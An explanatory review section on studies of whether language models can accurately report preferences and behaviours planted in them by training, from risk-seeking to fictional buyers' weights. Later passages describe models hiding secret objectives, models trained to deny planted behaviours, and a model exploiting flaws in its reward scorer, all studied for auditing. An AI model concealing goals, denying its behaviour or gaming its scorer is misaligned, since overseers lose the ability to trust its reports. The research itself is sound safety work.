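With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what an accurate self-report would be. Even a report that fits the model's behavior may only repeat what is true of most AI assistants. Researchers can address these problems by planting a preference, that is, training the model on example choices until it chooses the way they want. If they pick the preference at random, general knowledge can't reveal it. They then know what the model was supposed to learn, though they still have to check that the training worked.

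### Models trained to take risks

Betley and colleagues used this design in their 2025 study *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained models to prefer risky options to safe ones in many scenarios, without labeling either option as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code also described this tendency, although the training included no requests to describe anything.

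*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments with open models. The questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The risk-trained model described its tendency in 100% of its answers, and the code-trained model did so in 82% to 85%, depending on how much of the network the training could change. A third model was trained to lead users into saying a secret word without using the word itself. It revealed the word in 56% to 72% of its answers.

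These questions are fairly easy to answer correctly without self-knowledge. A model that has learned to pick the risky option thousands of times may pick the word "risk" over "safety" for the same reason.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The risk training in effect added one nearly constant pattern to them, whatever the text was about. Adding such a pattern directly, without the rest of the training, also made the model describe itself as risky. In a version trained to play safe, the pattern was linked to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The training may therefore push the model toward the general idea of risk or caution, changing its choices and its self-description together.

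The method also failed on a harder case. Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned the rule almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at answering questions about whether it had such a trigger. The team therefore could not reproduce a positive result from Betley's study. This matters for predicting values because developers often want to know whether a model behaves well except under certain conditions.

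### Random preferences for fictional buyers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences that were much harder to guess. They worked with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini:

1. They made up 100 buyers, many named after fictional characters, and gave each one a type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. The options always differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.
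2. For each buyer, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. A negative weight means that the buyer wants less of that attribute.
3. They trained each model on 50 choices per buyer, or 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training examples.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each buyer and used a statistical model to estimate the weights behind them.
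5. In separate sessions, they showed the models further choices and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models did not state a choice, so they could not infer their weights from one.

A buyer's score for an option is the sum of its attributes, each converted to a common scale and multiplied by its weight. In an invented example, Macbeth gives size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. Sizes from 500 to 1,500 square feet and ceilings from 8 to 12 feet both convert to a scale from 0 to 1.

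| Condo | Size | Ceiling | Macbeth's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 sq ft (0.50) | 12 ft (1.00) | 80 × 0.50 − 60 × 1.00 = −20 |
| B | 700 sq ft (0.20) | 9 ft (0.25) | 80 × 0.20 − 60 × 0.25 = 1 |

Macbeth takes B, the smaller condo with the lower ceiling. A model that relied on common sense would report that he likes high ceilings. To report his preferences correctly, a model must have learned the negative weight on ceiling height from his choices.

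The next table shows correlations with the weights that the models actually used when choosing.

| Compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The training on choices gave the models preferences to report, since the untrained models' reports had almost no relation to the weights. But the trained models' reports were still a moderate guide at best, because a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The weights the researchers had drawn would have predicted the models' choices much better than the models' own reports did.

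These preferences are closer to values than a general taste for risk is, because a set of weights describes a trade-off, such as how much extra space would make up for a higher ceiling. But each set applies to only one kind of purchase, while a value has to show across many situations. The models were also choosing on behalf of a character, so the reports describe Macbeth's preferences as the model had learned them and may not show what the Assistant knows about its own.

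### Training models to report accurately

For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models therefore could not have memorized the answers. They had become better at reporting preferences they had learned only from choices. The "correct" reports gave the target weights, so the limit for this kind of training was the score for reproducing those weights perfectly, which was 0.84 or 0.87. The trained models came close to that limit. Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

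The training also improved reports on preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, and the models had to rely on their existing ideas about questions such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

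This is a promising result for developers, who mostly want to know about preferences they did not plant. But it loses the main advantage of the design, because an outsider might have guessed the same weights. A model's ideas about Jean Valjean come from general knowledge, which other models share. The study did not test whether an outside model could guess the weights. The training may have taught the models to turn common sense into better numerical estimates rather than to draw on information about themselves.

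### When accurate reports appear

A model can learn to act on a preference long before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and followed them through training, again using only choices. Early in training, the weights behind the choices of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

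Smaller models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report their preferences accurately. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, which the researchers can't fully explain.

They suspected that what mattered was where in the network the preference was stored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If a preference takes effect only in late layers, it can still tip a choice between A and B, but it may come too late for the parts of the network that put information into words. Two experiments support this explanation:

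- **Removing layers.** They removed what training had added to Qwen3-32B, a few layers at a time. In the later version, with accurate reports, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than in the version with poor reports.
- **Restricting training.** Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences after ordinary training. When the researchers allowed training to change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Allowing changes only in later layers did not help.

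The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the location themselves and the reports improved.

The long delay does not occur in every model. In Google's Gemma-4, either accurate choices and accurate reports developed together or the reports stayed poor, although the version with accurate reports again stored its preferences earlier. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. That was a single run, but it suggests that reasoning can sometimes compensate when a model can't report a preference directly.

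### Looking for the same parts at work

Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether accurate reports use the same parts of the network as the choices they describe. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the parts at once, because switching off each part in turn and measuring the change in output is slow in a large network. They turned up everything that training had added, from off to fully on, in small steps. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the output was to each part, then added up the results to score each part's contribution.

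They scored the parts once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of scores were. A similarity of 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 means the two sets were unrelated. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36).

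A direct test supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parts that had mattered most for one task, then ran the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

If this worked reliably, an auditor could judge whether to trust a report without being able to check its content, but the two groups currently overlap too much to classify a single model. Every accurate model was also built on the late version of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one on the early version, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the late version's longer training. Across 100 characters within the early version, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

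### Stored facts and introspection

An accurate report on a planted preference does not prove that the model introspected on that preference. Training might have stored a separate fact, such as "I am risk-seeking", which the model repeats when asked. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because training leads to the report without going through the preference. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not distinguish this from introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own study. Singh and colleagues, who set stricter conditions for introspection, also raise the problem.

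Bypassing does happen in simpler cases. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the actual signals. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with a random one, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the activation from other clues. Including replaced activations in the training largely fixed this. The same test isn't available for values because nobody can yet replace a preference so cleanly.

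Atkinson's results make it less likely that the accurate models' reports rely on a fact completely separate from what drives their choices, since the same parts of the network contributed to both. But this doesn't establish monitoring, because the choice and the report could each draw on one stored preference without the model observing itself choose.

Whether a model's report comes from a stored fact or from something more like self-observation matters much less for prediction than for introspection. A developer who wants to know what the model will choose can use an accurate report from either source. Similarly, people usually learn that they are colorblind from a test, since they can't notice colors they have never seen, but their statement is no less useful for predicting which colors they will confuse.

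The difference matters in practice when circumstances change. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't provide a fact for every one. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that training with replaced values improved reports about neurons most on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali. A stored fact can also go out of date, as happened when training some models on records of their own behavior changed that behavior.

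### Whether harmful models describe themselves as harmful

Preferences about condos carry no stigma, so they can't show whether a model will admit to something bad. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

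To measure harm, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models in several formats whether they were harmful. Both scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes. Before any of this training, measured harm averaged 0.07.

| Latest training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
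| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. That is a strong result, but these versions differed in how harmful they were much more than rival commercial models are likely to.

The second row is the most worrying because, after the corrective trivia training, self-rated harm fell almost to zero while a good deal of measured harm remained, mainly in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked. The two scales are not equivalent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the self-ratings clearly fell further than the behavior improved.

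The result in the first row has another possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions falsely might call itself harmful because it judges that answer to be false. This explanation doesn't apply to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings also rose, though less.

### Training models to reveal what they hide

Some models don't volunteer information they have about their behavior, so researchers have tried to train them to be more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer was correct. In later tasks, they gave the model an objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective secret. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterward,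 it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time.

The objective was in the model's instructions, however, so the model only had to be honest about something it could read. It also confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it. The study therefore shows that training can make a model more candid, but not that it can give a model knowledge of its own tendencies. Asking the model whether its behavior was harmful worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to themselves.

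In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own behavior. They hoped the same add-on would work on versions it had never been trained with.

The add-on helped to some extent. One benchmark had 56 models, each with a planted behavior and further training not to admit it. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behavior 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another test used a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies. With the add-on, it admitted to 16 of its 52 planted behaviors, up from two, but it never mentioned the aim that connected them.

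The add-on also produced many false confessions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried it on seven planted behaviors and found that its success rate ranged from nearly 100% to zero, depending on the behavior. Where it failed, more than 95% of the reports described behaviors the model didn't have. They also built a separate add-on for each model from its own training data. These add-ons detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. But this method requires access to the training data, and someone with that access could learn a lot by reading it.

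An auditor can use an unreliable confession as a lead and then test for the behavior. Such a confession is much less useful for predicting behavior, particularly when the auditor doesn't know how often the method produces false confessions.

### Why ordinary models still predict themselves poorly

By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar found that ordinary models' forecasts of their own behavior barely track what they do. The results differ partly because the models had to report different things. Plunkett's training gave each buyer one consistent rule, and the models had to report exactly the numbers in that rule. An ordinary model's tendency to give in to users comes from many kinds of training and may follow no such rule. Blandfort and Pawar's models also had to forecast how this tendency varies across 23 exam subjects, which is harder than reporting whether it exists.

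Planted preferences are also changes to a model, which may be easier to report than habits it already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by building a behavior into the model before making any of the training versions. With their add-on, the model revealed the behavior in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behaviors later.

Another difference is that post-training has already taught models an answer to questions about misconduct, while no answer about ceiling heights makes an assistant look good. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that models asked general questions about themselves fall back on claims learned in extensive character training, such as being helpful and harmless. In Shenoy's tests of three Qwen3 models without the add-on, fewer than 10% of answers revealed the planted behavior, and larger models did no better than small ones.

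A model can also have a consistent habit without being able to describe it. At the early stage of its training, Qwen3-32B already chose much as its buyers would, and an observer could have inferred its preferences from its choices, but its own reports of them were nearly useless. An ordinary model may likewise be poor at reporting many of the values that its choices show.
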